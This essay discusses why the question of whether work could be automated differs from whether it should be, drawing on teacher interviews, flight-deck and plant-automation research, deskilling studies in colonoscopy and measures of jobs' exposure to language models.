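# Which work could be automated and which work should be: why the two questions have different answers

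## What does it mean to ask whether work could be automated, and whether it should be?

Automation means that a machine does a piece of work from start to finish, with little or no human involvement. Whether a machine could do a given piece of work is a question about technology, while whether it should is a question about the people who do the work now and those who pay for it, rely on it or profit from it. The answers often differ. For instance, software can mark a school quiz from an answer key, but some teachers still insist on marking it by hand.

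A task could be automated if existing technology can do it to an acceptable standard, whatever people think of that. "Should" is harder to define because people use it in two senses. They may mean that those affected want a machine to do the task, which a researcher can find out by asking them. Or they may mean that it would be good or right for a machine to do it, considering everyone affected. Only the second sense is desirability. What people want is often the best evidence of what is desirable, but it can mislead.

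Farooq, Khan and Raza (2026), in *Standard-Anchored Delegation in Teachers' Use of Generative AI*, interviewed 13 teachers in Punjab, Pakistan, about which parts of their work they would give to AI. One, who teaches mathematics to classes of 50 to 70, said polio campaigns, elections and exam duty pull government teachers out of the classroom until they have missed a month of lessons. This teacher expected that teachers returning to such a backlog would stop weighing the consequences of using AI: "We won't even consider whether the effect is negative or positive." Their strong desire for help would be good evidence about their workload but poor evidence about whether the help was good for the class.

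### Tasks, occupations and O*NET

A whole job is too large a unit for either question, because its tasks can differ too much for one answer to cover them all. The usual catalogue of jobs in this field is O*NET, the Occupational Information Network, a free database sponsored by the US Department of Labor. It profiles more than 900 occupations and contains over 19,000 task statements. The 38 tasks it lists for elementary school teachers have little in common. They include grading homework, setting lesson objectives, counselling struggling pupils, meeting parents, supervising the cafeteria and seeing children onto the bus.

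Researchers treat an occupation as a bundle of tasks, and a task as one identifiable piece of work. The history in *Agentic AI and Occupational Displacement* (2026) shows how much this choice affects the results. Carl Frey and Michael Osborne rated 702 US occupations as wholes and put 47% at high risk of computerisation. When Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn looked at the tasks inside the jobs, the high-risk share fell to between 9% and 14% across the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, because jobs rated high-risk as wholes also contained tasks that were hard to automate.

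Tasks have no natural size, so every study has to pick one. *Future of Work with AI Agents* (Shao, Zope and colleagues, 2025), a Stanford study that surveyed 1,500 US workers in 104 occupations, used tasks with several steps, such as analyzing financial statements to judge the risk of a loan, which is a credit analyst's work. It left out small activities such as tracking goods. The tasks came from O*NET, a database that describes jobs as they are and so, as the researchers acknowledge, misses new tasks that AI creates.

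Breaking jobs into tasks can also go too far. Garicano, Li and Wu point out in *Weak Bundle, Strong Bundle* that labour markets price jobs, not tasks. The effect of AI on an occupation therefore depends both on which tasks AI can do and on how costly it is to separate those tasks from the rest of the job. For example, a teacher who marks thirty exercise books in the evening knows the next morning who has not understood fractions. If software does the marking, the teacher gains an evening but loses some of that knowledge, unless somebody finds another way to supply it.

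### Automation and augmentation

A machine can also help with a task that a person still does and is responsible for. Economists call this augmentation, and the line between it and automation is gradual. Shao and colleagues divide the range into a five-level Human Agency Scale. At H1, an AI agent (software that plans its own steps and uses other software to carry them out) does the task alone, and at H2 it needs a little human input. At H3, the person and the agent work as equal partners and do better than either would alone. At H4, the agent needs human input to complete the task, and at H5 it cannot function without continuous human involvement. Tasks at H1 and H2 suit automation, while tasks at H3 to H5 suit augmentation. The levels describe only how much the work needs a person, so a higher level is not necessarily better.

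Whether a tool replaces a worker's skills or adds to them can decide what the worker earns. *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence* (Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson, 2026) describes two hypothetical tools for aircraft mechanics. The United States has 161,000 of these mechanics, and their median pay is $79,000. The "Automator" watches through cameras and sensors on a hard hat and tells the wearer what to do. Anyone who can use basic tools and follow directions can then do the job, so airlines no longer need to pay for a trained mechanic's skills, and wages fall. The "Assistant" uses the mechanic's photographs and test data to suggest what to check, and it completes the paperwork. It helps only people who already know aircraft, and it lets them take on harder repairs.

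Augmentation is not always better than automation. The three economists don't object to automation as such, since it let people measure their own blood sugar cheaply and with almost no effort, a task that once took an expert. Their Assistant augments mechanics' work, but it may hurt experienced mechanics, because novices who use it can compete for work that used to go to veterans.

A single task can include parts that people would give to AI and parts they would keep for themselves. Nine of the 13 teachers in Punjab accepted AI drafting lesson plans or doing more of the work on them, but none accepted an AI draft of the lesson's objectives. One teacher said AI could propose activities and draft the sequence, while she decided what the pupils should learn and how the lesson would run.

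### Five questions that sound like one

Somebody who asks whether AI will take over a task may be asking any of five things.

1. Can a machine do it? Trials and expert ratings can answer this. Many studies estimate something looser, which they call exposure: how far a technology could do or speed up the tasks in a job.
2. Does it pay? In the economists' usual model, which *AI and jobs* (2025) sets out, a firm compares the unit cost of doing each task with labour and with capital, and gives the task to whichever is cheaper.
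3. Will employers adopt it? Law, habit and the way an organisation runs can all hold up a machine that works and pays.
4. Do the people affected want it? Shao and colleagues asked workers to suppose that AI could do a task for them completely, and then to rate from 1 to 5 how much they wanted it to. The wording settles the question of capability in advance, so that the answer measures desire alone.
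5. Would it be right? Trials and polls can inform this answer but cannot supply it.

School teaching shows how a task can pass some of these tests and fail others. Lesson planning passes most of them. A chatbot can draft a plan, and one science teacher in Punjab dictates requests by voice message while commuting between schools. Teachers need to check the drafts, since ChatGPT may explain a topic in far more depth than the syllabus requires, but using AI still seems to save time. In the Walton Family Foundation's *The AI Dividend* (2025), US teachers who used AI at least weekly reported saving 5.9 hours a week across all their uses of it. Ipsos (2026), polling for the broadcaster NPR, found that 62% of US teachers had used AI for their work, and 52% of those had used it to plan lessons. Ash and Senseman's *Most Teachers Receive No Formal Guidance on AI Use*, a Gallup survey of 2,069 public-school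 teachers, found that only 18% had any formal guidance from administrators.

Marking a quiz with an answer key is one of the easiest school tasks to automate. Yet *Practitioner Beliefs and Behaviors in AI-Enhanced Education* (2026) surveyed 72 educators, three quarters of them active or advanced AI users, and found that 47% used AI at least occasionally for lesson plans but only 8% used it to automate grading. The interviews with 13 teachers in Punjab suggest one explanation. Six would let AI draft the marking of a quiz or do most of it, three wanted it only for ideas or checks, and three didn't want it used at all. Four out of five private school teachers were willing to let AI draft or do most of the marking, compared with one out of six government school teachers. The government teachers who refused had answer keys and could have checked the AI's marking. They refused because they expected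 pupils to look for the teacher's own effort in the marking and to see AI as a shortcut. Thirteen interviews are too few to show how common that attitude is, but they do show that teachers may not want to automate a task even when it is easy to automate and check.

Employers may also decide this for teachers. In March 2026 the New York City Department of Education (2026) recommended AI for brainstorming and first drafts of routine messages, and prohibited it for grading, care and counselling. According to Hidalgo (2026), in *NYC's DOE AI Ban?*, the city's stricter September policy still allows teachers to plan lessons with AI but not to grade with it or use it to counsel a pupil in crisis.

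Comforting a pupil passes few tests for automation other than cost. A chatbot can send a kind message almost for free, but whether that amounts to comforting the child is open to dispute. Eleven of the 13 teachers in Punjab kept AI out of this part of their work. "Teacher is not a robot. Teacher is a mentor," one of them said. Teachers may refuse for either of two reasons. They may object that the machine does not know the child. In that case, describing the child to it should help, and one teacher did accept draft wording after supplying the pupil's circumstances. Or they may believe that comfort has to come from a person. This principle-based objection remains however well the machine performs, and Farooq and colleagues think it fits the eleven refusals better.

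### The four groups whose answers can differ

"The people affected" includes at least four groups: the workers who do the task, the customers who receive it or pay for it, the owners who profit from it, and the wider public. With the Automator, mechanics lose pay, airlines save money, and passengers presumably get cheaper flights. People who never fly can be affected too. Acemoglu and colleagues note that job losses, especially when concentrated in one community, contribute to early deaths, family break-up and drug abuse.

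Automation can also help some workers and hurt others. Ride-hailing apps removed the need for taxi drivers to know the streets, and drivers' earnings fell relative to the average. But the number of drivers in the United States rose by around 60% between 2000 and 2018, probably because the job no longer required that knowledge, and the newcomers now far outnumber the drivers who lost out.

In a public school, the customers are pupils and their parents, and the education authority takes the role of an owner. New York's guidance of March 2026 allowed pupils to use AI if their teachers took care. Thousands of parents petitioned for a moratorium (Gould, 2026, *NYC public schools to ban AI for teaching students below 9th grade*), and in September the city paused AI use by pupils through eighth grade for a year, which affects about 600,000 children. Parents elsewhere seem to agree. The Institute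 for Family Studies' *Parents Support Pausing AI in Schools By 3-to-1* found 75% support for a pause.

The wider public can object even to uses that teachers like. A poll of 1,005 US adults found that support for teachers using AI to prepare lesson plans had dropped from 62% to 49% in a year (Education Week, 2025). Workers can also misjudge what their customers object to. One teacher in Punjab predicted that pupils would dismiss any feedback that involved AI. The only pupil Farooq and colleagues interviewed did not object to AI wording as long as it conveyed the teacher's own reading of the work, but rejected feedback that a teacher had pasted in without reading.

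### Four combinations of "could" and "should"

Whether a machine can do a task and whether it should are separate questions, so there are four possible combinations. The examples in the "should" columns are judgements that readers may dispute.

| | Should automate | Should not automate |
|---|---|---|
| **Machines can do it** | Measuring a diabetic's blood sugar | Watching staff in their homes for signs of idleness |
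| **Machines cannot do it yet** | Clearing up a classroom after a painting lesson | Comforting a crying six-year-old in the playground |

Blood-sugar meters serve patients, and hardly anybody regrets them. Acemoglu and colleagues describe a different use of technology at Teleperformance, a call-centre contractor, which began to run AI on live video from employees' homes to flag workers who eat at their desks or look at their phones. They call this kind of workplace surveillance far more pernicious than ordinary automation. Few teachers would miss scraping paint off tables, but robots cannot yet work reliably in a classroom full of small chairs and wet paper. Comforting a six-year-old requires holding the child and knowing something about them.

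When work both could and should be automated, there is little to argue about except who bears the losses from the change. When it neither could nor should be, nobody has a decision to make yet. The decisions are harder when the two answers differ. If a machine can do work that people would rather it didn't, employers are tempted to automate it to save money, so keeping the work with people requires employers to hold back or someone else to make them. If people want to be rid of work that no machine can do, someone has to pay for the research, and people's wish to be rid of the work doesn't guarantee that anyone will. An estimate of what machines can do cannot identify either case, because it leaves out what people want and what would be good for them.

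Shao and colleagues sorted 844 tasks into four similar zones, but they compared experts' ratings of what machines can do with what workers want, which is narrower than what would be right. As machines improve, tasks move from the lower row of the table to the upper one, and refusing to automate them begins to cost money, which it didn't when the machines were useless.

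## Where did the distinction come from?

Decades before economists began to estimate how much work machines could take over, psychologists and engineers were asking whether machines should take it over. The question came up in cockpits and control rooms, where a person and a machine share one job and dividing it badly can kill people.

### Fitts's list

In 1950 the US Air Navigation Development Board funded a study of what people and machines should each do in a future air traffic control system. Fitts and nine other psychologists wrote the report, *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System* (1951), which contains a comparison of people and machines that engineers still call the Fitts list.

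| People were better at | Machines were better at |
|---|---|
| Noticing faint lights and sounds | Reacting fast and applying great force smoothly |
| Recognising patterns | Repetitive, routine work |
| Improvising | Holding information briefly and then erasing it |
| Remembering a great deal for years and recalling the relevant part | Calculating and deducing |
| Reasoning from particular cases to a general rule | Doing many things at once |
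| Exercising judgement | |

Fitts and his colleagues were more careful than a literal reading of their list, which would give each function to whichever side does it better. They warned that nobody could foresee what machines engineers would build. They doubted the common plan of having a person watch a machine work, because people with little to do grow bored and inattentive. They preferred to have machines monitor people and, for example, stop a controller from assigning two aircraft to the same block of airspace. They also noted that a pilot who relies too much on the autopilot may lose some skill at flying by hand.

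Most later readers remembered only the list, and many attacked it. *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation* (de Winter and Dodou, 2011) collects sixty years of these objections. Jordan argued in 1963 that comparing people with machines in engineering terms ends with no people in the system, because engineers can eventually build a machine for any function they can describe exactly enough to compare. Fitts had seen the same problem a year earlier, and called his own attempt at a list "trivial and somewhat misleading". Dekker and Woods objected in 2002 that people and computers have no fixed strengths to compare, because a new machine changes the person's work and creates new weaknesses, often ones its designers didn't expect. The list also leaves out whether people like the work, what the machine costs and what society values.

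De Winter and Dodou still defend the list. They treat it as a scientific theory that explains which functions engineers automate, and it does well as one because engineers do mostly automate what machines do better. But this defense doesn't support using the list as advice, since engineers may be wrong to automate on that basis. Advice based on ability also goes out of date quickly. Computers now do some of the reasoning from cases that Fitts's group reserved for people, and the list gives no reason to keep work with a person once a machine has caught up.

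### The flight deck

By 1980, cheap microprocessors let engineers automate many tasks pilots did by hand. In *Flight-Deck Automation*, a paper for the US space agency NASA, Wiener and Curry (1980) wrote that the question was now "not whether a function can be automated, but whether it should be". They suspected that cockpits already had more automation than was best for safety.

They weren't against automation in general. Investigators blamed human error for more than half of aircraft accidents, and crashes into terrain fell sharply after Congress required a ground proximity warning in 1974, even though pilots complained about its false alarms. Airlines also stood to gain financially, since a 3% fuel saving could have raised profits by 23% at one large US carrier.

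They worried that automation brings errors of its own. In March 1979, a Swift Aire Lines Nord 262 took off from Los Angeles with a device that detects a loss of engine power and turns that engine's propeller blades edge-on to the wind. The device was meant to keep the crew from shutting down the wrong engine. A broken hose in the sensor triggered it on the healthy right engine. The crew then shut down the left engine, the only one still driving the aircraft, and the plane crashed in the Pacific, killing people on board. In December 1972, the crew of an Eastern Airlines L-1011 near Miami were busy with a landing-gear light that had failed to come on. They didn't notice that the autopilot had disengaged, and they flew into the ground.

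Wiener and Curry knew of no accident in which investigators had cited lost flying skill, but instructors were seeing it in training. One airline's training manager wrote that good first officers with only eight or nine months on the highly automated L-1011 had become complacent by the time they moved to the older Boeing 707 to train as captains. The airline doubled part of their training. Many pilots regularly switched the autopilot off to keep in practice.

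The paper distinguishes automation that flies the aircraft while the pilot monitors it from automation that monitors, as a warning system does, while the pilot flies. Automating both tasks can lead to boredom, complacency and a loss of competence, and automating neither leaves the crew overworked and tired.

Their guidelines are mostly about how to automate well, and less about which functions not to automate. Pilots should understand a system well enough to see when it is going wrong, and the system should do the task the way its users want. Older autopilots waggled the wings so much when following ground navigation stations that many airline pilots never used that feature, even on coast-to-coast flights. Designers should keep peak workload down so that crews have time to monitor, and airlines should train and evaluate crews on monitoring and expose them to every form of alert.

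So the "should" in this paper is mainly about safety. Wiener and Curry also asked how automation would affect pilots' job satisfaction and prestige, and thought this might turn out to matter most, because it affects how pilots approach the work. They set aside the crewless airliner because they judged it socially and politically unacceptable, though technically conceivable. NASA and the industry then held a workshop on whether flight-deck functions should always be automated, which Boehm-Davis, Curry and colleagues recorded in *Human Factors of Flight-deck Automation* (1981).

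### Why the person in reserve loses the skill to help

Bainbridge (1983) explained in *Ironies of Automation* how these problems produce one another. She was a psychologist at University College London, and most of her examples come from industrial plants that run continuously. A designer who thinks operators are unreliable automates as much as possible. The operator is left with the tasks the designer didn't know how to automate, which usually means watching the machine and taking over when it fails.

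People are bad at monitoring. Even a highly motivated person can't keep paying attention to a display for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. An alarm can do the monitoring instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm is broken.

Taking over is harder still, because physical skills fade without use. An experienced operator brings a process to a new level with a few smooth adjustments, while a novice overshoots and makes it swing above and below the target. After enough time spent only monitoring, the expert may perform like the novice. Knowledge of the plant fades too, since people recall best what they use often. The operator also lacks a feel for what the process is currently doing. Operators who ran plants by hand would come in 15 to 30 minutes early to get one, but somebody answering an alarm has no time for that. The emergency probably calls for unusual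 actions, so the person who steps in needs more skill than an ordinary shift demands but has had less practice.

The problem could stay hidden in the first generation of automated plants because the people watching the machines had once run the process by hand. Bainbridge didn't expect later operators to have that skill. She also pointed out that the most successful systems, which hardly ever need a person to step in, may need the most spending on training. She suggested letting operators run the process by hand for a short time in every shift, or practise on simulators, though a simulator can't reproduce a fault nobody has foreseen. Operators sometimes wanted the work back. At one plant she knew of, managers had to be present at night to stop the operators from switching the process to manual.

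This reason not to automate applies only where a person has to take over when the automation fails. If a plant can shut itself down cheaply and safely, losing the old skill doesn't make it less safe, but an aircraft in the air can't simply stop. For systems like that, Bainbridge thought the Fitts list was no longer enough, because it ignores how the person and the computer work together and how the person stays skilled and motivated.

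### A test of skill loss in colonoscopy

Emergencies in plants and cockpits are too rare to easily show how much skill people have lost. Colonoscopy is a better test because a doctor can work with AI one day and without it the next. The doctor passes a camera through the bowel to find and remove adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and the AI marks suspicious spots on the screen. The usual measure of a doctor's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

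Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres, each of whom had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The centres introduced AI at the end of 2021 and then used it or not depending on the date. The researchers compared 795 examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction with 648 done without AI in the three months after. The detection rate fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The fall remained after they adjusted for the patients' age and sex.

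The study can't show that AI caused the fall. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, and the centres filled the free places from their waiting lists, so the number of examinations nearly doubled. The later patients may have had fewer adenomas. Doctors using the AI found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, a lower rate than before it was introduced, which would be odd if the AI helped and the patients were alike. The number of advanced adenomas (the more dangerous kind) per examination hardly changed.

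If AI did cause the fall, lack of practice is an unlikely explanation, since the doctors were still doing nearly half their examinations unaided. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that people come to rely on the AI and are less motivated and focused without it. This differs from the slow decay Bainbridge described and could set in much faster.

A newer trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no significant loss. It followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again, and measured the share of examinations that found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more. For the six experienced doctors, the rate went from 28.3% to 26.7% and then 27.2%, with no significant change. For the seven less experienced doctors, it rose from 31.9%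 to 39.5% with AI, then fell to 36.3% without it. That final rate was not significantly different from their starting rate after adjusting for differences between the doctors. A small loss among the experienced doctors is still possible, but one as large as the Polish figure is unlikely, though the two studies used different measures and different software. The evidence on the less experienced doctors is weaker, because three of them did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase.

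In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in diagnosis, Sánchez (2026) concludes that the evidence of harm from relying on AI does not establish how large or lasting the effects are. That seems right for colonoscopy. Hospitals have good reason to keep measuring how well their doctors perform without AI, but possible skill loss is not yet a strong reason to do without it.

### Choosing how much to automate

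Fitts's list assigns each function to either a person or a machine. In 2000 Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens described many options in between in *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation*. They divided a task into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and doing it. Each stage can be automated to a different level, from a person doing everything to a computer acting alone and ignoring the person. The colonoscopy software, for example, automates part of the analysis and leaves the decision and the removal to the doctor.

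To choose a level of automation, the designer first considers how it would affect the person's workload, grasp of the situation, alertness and skill. The designer then considers how reliable the machine is and how serious the consequences of a wrong decision would be, and lowers the level if either is a problem. In air traffic control, the three researchers favoured a lot of automation in gathering and analysing information, but for risky decisions they wanted the computer to do no more than suggest an option to the controller. This procedure gives designers a way to act on Bainbridge's concerns, but it is still about performance. It gives no reason to limit automation if the machine is reliable enough and does the operator no harm.

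### Tasks a computer ought not to do

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, had already given a different kind of reason in his 1976 book *Computer Power and Human Reason*. In the 1960s he had written ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist, largely by turning people's statements into questions. People confided in it, and some psychiatrists thought such programs might one day treat patients. This appalled him. He argued that computers ought not to do certain tasks, such as therapy and judging in court, whether or not they could. He thought this work depends on respect and understanding between people, and on a wisdom that computers don't have.

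The AI pioneer John McCarthy had challenged Weizenbaum to name something that judges know and nobody could tell a computer. Weizenbaum answered that the matter was ethical, so questions beginning with "can" could not settle it. He objected on principle, like the Punjab teachers who would not let AI comfort a pupil. The weakness of his objection is that it gives no test for disputed cases. People who think therapy is a meeting between two people will probably agree with him, but those who only want patients to recover will ask whether automated therapy achieves that.

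### What people said about 100 tasks

Weizenbaum spoke for himself, and the engineers spoke for safety. Lubars and Tan (2019), in *Ask not what AI can do, but what AI should do*, asked members of the public how much of various tasks they would give to AI. They thought that four factors would explain the answers:

- **Motivation:** whether people enjoy the task, want to master it or think it valuable.
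- **Difficulty:** how much effort, expertise, creativity and social skill it takes.
- **Risk:** how likely mistakes are, how much harm they do and whether someone must answer for them.
- **Trust:** whether people think the AI is able, will act in their interests and needs to explain itself.

They chose 100 tasks from research papers, the media and everyday life, and collected 1,000 responses through Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs. Each person rated one task, picked at random, on the components of these factors. Half imagined doing the task themselves, and half imagined asking someone else, such as a doctor, to do it. Everyone then chose among no AI, a person leading with AI's help, AI leading with a person's help, and full automation.

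Few people chose full automation, and it was not the average preference for any of the 100 tasks. The most common choice was a person leading with help from AI. Trust, meaning the belief that the AI could do the task reliably, correlated most strongly with willingness to hand a task over. The correlation was 0.52 when people considered handing over their own task and 0.59 when they considered an expert doing so, where 1 would be a perfect match. People were less willing to hand over tasks that need social skill or creativity. Motivation, risk and the need for an explanation had no significant correlation with the answers once Lubars and Tan corrected for the number of tests they ran.

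Motivation still seemed to decide some cases. People rated AI almost as able to read bedtime stories to their child as to schedule an important business meeting (3.2 and 3.6 out of 5). They thought scheduling the meeting was riskier, yet they were content to let AI lead on it and wanted to do the reading, which they enjoyed far more, mostly themselves.

The survey is better evidence about general attitudes than about any one task, because only four or five people in each half rated each task and they barely agreed with one another. House cleaning was among the tasks they disagreed about most. The answers also date from 2019, before most people had used a capable chatbot, and came from people doing online piecework, few of whom would have done the medical or legal tasks they rated.

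The result on trust also shows how hard it is to ask about "should" separately from "could". The best predictor of whether people wanted AI to do a task was whether they thought it could. Some of those who refused may have objected only because they expected the machine to fail, and would accept a better one. Six years later, Shao and colleagues dealt with this by telling workers to assume that the AI could do the task completely.

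## How is it measured what machines could do, and what do the measures leave out?

Lubars and Tan asked people what they wanted from AI, and the answers depended heavily on what people thought AI could do. Economists who study automation have mostly avoided this problem by measuring capability alone. This made sense because they were trying to explain wages and employment, and a machine can lower someone's pay whether or not anybody likes it. Their measures have changed along with the machines, from scoring how routine a job was in 2003 to, in some cases now, counting what people do with chatbots.

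### Routine work

By the 1990s economists knew that technical progress had raised the demand for skilled workers relative to unskilled ones. In 2003 David Autor, Frank Levy and Richard Murnane offered an explanation based on what computers do. A computer of that time followed explicit rules, so it could take over a task only if somebody could write the rules down. Autor, Levy and Murnane called such tasks routine. Bookkeeping and repetitive assembly work are routine. Persuading a customer, writing a legal brief and driving a truck are not, because they rely on know-how that people can't fully put into words.

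In Autor, Levy and Murnane's model, firms buy more computers for routine tasks as computers get cheaper, and hire fewer people to do those tasks. They also want more people for analysis and problem-solving, since cheap records and calculations make an analyst more productive. Autor, Levy and Murnane followed the tasks in US jobs from 1960 to 1998 and concluded that their model could explain about 60% of the shift in demand towards college graduates after 1970. The model also fits the shrinking share of jobs in the middle of the pay scale, such as clerical and factory work, many of which are routine. *Automation, New Work, & Human Expertise* (Autor, 2024) charts this polarisation in 23 OECD countries between 1995 and 2015.

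Researchers score how routine a job is from its O*NET ratings. *occ2vec* (2021) lists the items in one version of the score, which counts work as routine and cognitive if workers must repeat the same tasks, be exact, and follow a structure set by somebody else. It counts work as routine and manual if equipment sets the pace and the worker controls machines.

All of these items describe the work rather than the machines that might do it. They were a fair stand-in for automatability as long as machines needed explicit rules, but a system that learns from examples doesn't need such rules. The three economists thought computers could barely affect truck driving, which is now an obvious target for self-driving vehicles.

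### The 47% estimate

In 2013 Frey and Osborne tried to assess future rather than past automation. They and a group of machine-learning researchers began by labelling 70 occupations as automatable or not, based on whether the best computer-controlled equipment, given enough data, could do the tasks of the job.

Frey and Osborne then gave a statistical model nine O*NET ratings for each occupation. The ratings stood for three things they thought machines were bad at: perception and manipulation (manual dexterity, for example), creative intelligence (originality) and social intelligence (persuasion). The model learned which ratings went with which labels, then calculated the probability that each of the 702 occupations could be automated. They called an occupation high-risk if its probability was above 70%, and 47% of US jobs were in such occupations.

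Frey and Osborne did not estimate how many jobs would disappear, though many readers took their result as a forecast that half of all jobs would. Their only timeframe was perhaps a decade or two. A score of 90% for an occupation means the model was fairly sure the experts would have called it automatable. If the experts misjudged what machines would be able to do, that error carried over into the estimates for all 702 occupations.

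Frey and Osborne underestimated some of what machines would be able to do. In *Rethinking Automation Risk*, a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, Broady, Dunson and Barr (2026) find that all three of Frey and Osborne's bottlenecks to automation have narrowed. In one experiment, people found jokes by ChatGPT 3.5 at least as funny as jokes by other people. In another, several language models averaged 82% on tests of emotional intelligence, compared with about 56% for people. Frey and Osborne had put the risk of automation at 3.8% for writers and 5.5% for editors. Their scores are now best read as a record of what well-informed people in 2013 expected machines to be able to do.

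### Exposure to language models

Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2023), in *GPTs are GPTs*, replaced the expert's yes or no with a rule about time. A task is exposed if a language model, or software built on one, would at least halve the time a person needs to do it at the same quality. The rater imagines a worker of average skill who has a laptop and a model that can take in no more than 2,000 words and knows nothing about the past year unless the worker supplies it. There are three labels:

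- **E0:** no exposure. The model saves less than half the time, or makes the result worse.
- **E1:** direct exposure. A chat window alone halves the time.
- **E2:** exposure through software. A chat window isn't enough, but it is easy to imagine a program built on the model that would halve the time.

A teacher who marks 30 essays at ten minutes each spends five hours. The task counts as exposed only if a language model can cut that to two and a half hours or less. With only a chat window, the teacher has to paste in the marking scheme and every essay, read each reply and copy out the grade, which may not save enough time. A program that accepts the marking scheme and all 30 essays at once and returns a letter grade for each could easily save enough. Eloundou and colleagues give this program as an example of E2.

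They add the labels up in three ways, and the choice among them makes a large difference to the result.

| Measure | How it counts tasks | Tasks exposed, by human raters | Tasks exposed, by GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| α (alpha) | E1 only | 15% | 14% |
| β (beta) | E1 plus half of E2 | 31% | 35% |
| ζ (zeta) | E1 plus all of E2 | 47% | 56% |

The essays are not counted under α, count as half under β and count fully under ζ. Eloundou and colleagues mainly use β because somebody still has to build the software. By that measure, about 80% of US workers are in occupations where at least a tenth of the tasks are exposed, and 19% are in occupations where at least half are. Better-paid jobs tend to be more exposed, the reverse of what Frey and Osborne found. In 2013 they put mathematicians' risk at 4.7%, but GPT-4 labelled all of mathematicians' tasks E1. Thirty-four occupations, including dishwashers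 and stonemasons, had no exposed tasks.

The labels for single tasks are less reliable than these totals. For 81% of tasks, human raters and GPT-4 agreed on whether a chat window was enough. But each said yes for only about one task in seven, and two raters who said yes that often, but at random, would agree about 75% of the time. The correlation between the two sets of labels was only 0.22, though it rose to 0.65 under ζ. The human raters were the researchers and people who had reviewed the output of OpenAI's models, and few of them had done the jobs in question.

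The rule is about capability, but opinions about what machines should do also affect the ratings. Equal quality means that the person who receives the work would not notice or care that a model had helped. The government teachers in Punjab who refused to let AI mark quizzes expected their pupils to care. If they are right, quiz marking should strictly count as E0 in their classrooms, however accurate the software is. The raters could not ask pupils whether they would care. Eloundou and colleagues noticed that both the human raters and GPT-4 tended to have trouble rating tasks where a rule or custom calls for human judgement or empathy, such as counselling.

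The researchers say that exposure doesn't separate tasks where a model would help a worker from tasks where it would replace one. It also doesn't predict when models will be adopted, and the researchers warn that technical feasibility "does not guarantee labor productivity or automation outcomes". Models could save a lot of time in the occupations at the top of the researchers' list, but that doesn't mean the models could do those jobs alone.

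### How the choices behind a score change it

Most later researchers also judged each of O*NET's tasks and added up the results, but some judged the tasks in other ways. Webb (2020) compared task descriptions with the text of patents, and Shao and colleagues collected experts' ratings of current AI. The Bureau of Labor Statistics now sorts jobs by exposure too, in its *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories* (2026).

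An occupation's exposure score depends on how the scores for its tasks are combined. Eloundou and colleagues found that barbers scored as fairly exposed when every task counted equally, however little it mattered to the job. *Estimating time spent on work tasks* (2026) weights tasks by how long workers spend on them. Bioinformatics technicians' exposure then rises from 0.86 to 0.96, on a scale where 1 means fully exposed, while that of loan interviewers and clerks falls from 0.84 to 0.79. These changes are modest, but they move some occupations into or out of the 25 most exposed.

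Many indexes now also rely on a language model for the ratings. This is cheap, but Eloundou and colleagues found that GPT-4's labels changed with the wording and order of the instructions. One remedy is to publish the instructions. *Who Counts as Exposed?* (2026) prints the exact text its models received for each task, including the occupation's description and any evidence the researchers had retrieved, so that others can repeat or criticise the exercise.

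Almost all of this work depends on one American database, O*NET, as the O*NET Center's own *AI Impact Review* observes. The same job title can mean different work in other countries. Earlier estimates of how many jobs people could do from home, also based on O*NET, were too high for poorer countries, where people in the same occupations use fewer digital tools. *The Delegation Divide* (2026) compares how much work people in different countries could hand to AI agents. When it replaced O*NET's tasks with a European list of skills, the slope that measures the gap between countries fell from 7.23 to 4.66, so more than a third of the gap had come from the choice of list.

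### What it costs to automate a task

A firm won't automate a task just because it can. *Beyond AI Exposure* (Svanberg, Li and colleagues, 2024) also accounts for the cost of building and running the system, but only for tasks that computer vision could do, such as inspecting goods by eye.

"Beyond AI Exposure" uses a small bakery as an example. Bakers spend about 6% of their time checking the quality of food. A bakery with five bakers earning $48,000 a year each would save around $14,000 a year by automating the checks, far less than it would cost to develop and maintain a computer vision system. The paper estimates that across the US economy, automation would be cost-effective for only 23% of the wages paid for vision tasks.

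The answer depends on scale, the date and the technology. A system that isn't worthwhile for one bakery could be if a supplier sold it to 5,000 of them. Vision systems needed training for each job, while a firm can put a general-purpose chatbot to work on a new task with a few sentences of instruction, so the 23% shouldn't be applied to language models. Even for language models, though, exposure can greatly overstate what firms will find worth automating.

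### What people already use AI for

Companies that run chatbots can see which tasks people use them for. Tomlinson, Jaffe and colleagues (2025), in *Working with AI*, analysed 200,000 anonymised conversations with Microsoft's Copilot from 2024. They matched the conversations to the work activities in O*NET and scored each occupation based on how much of its work people were doing with Copilot, how well that went and how much of each activity the AI could handle. Interpreters and translators scored 0.49 and dishwashers 0.02.

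They also separated what the user was trying to do from what the AI did. When someone asks a chatbot how to print a document, the user is trying to operate office equipment, while the chatbot is doing the work of a trainer. The same conversation can therefore help workers in one occupation and compete with workers in another.

Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, publishes a similar record called the Economic Index, most recently updated in June 2026. It covers hundreds of occupations and distinguishes between people who work with Claude on a task and people who hand the task over. People quickly took up AI for work tasks. The Stanford SALT Lab, where Shao and colleagues did their study, cites data from early 2025 showing that in 36% of occupations, people used AI for at least a quarter of the tasks. Broady and colleagues report that by March 2026, Anthropic estimated from its own usage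 data that nearly 75% of programming tasks were automatable. Free Press Journal's *AI Adoption Soars as Anthropic Report Highlights Productivity Gains* cites a later Anthropic report in which 93% of conversations with Claude produced something useful.

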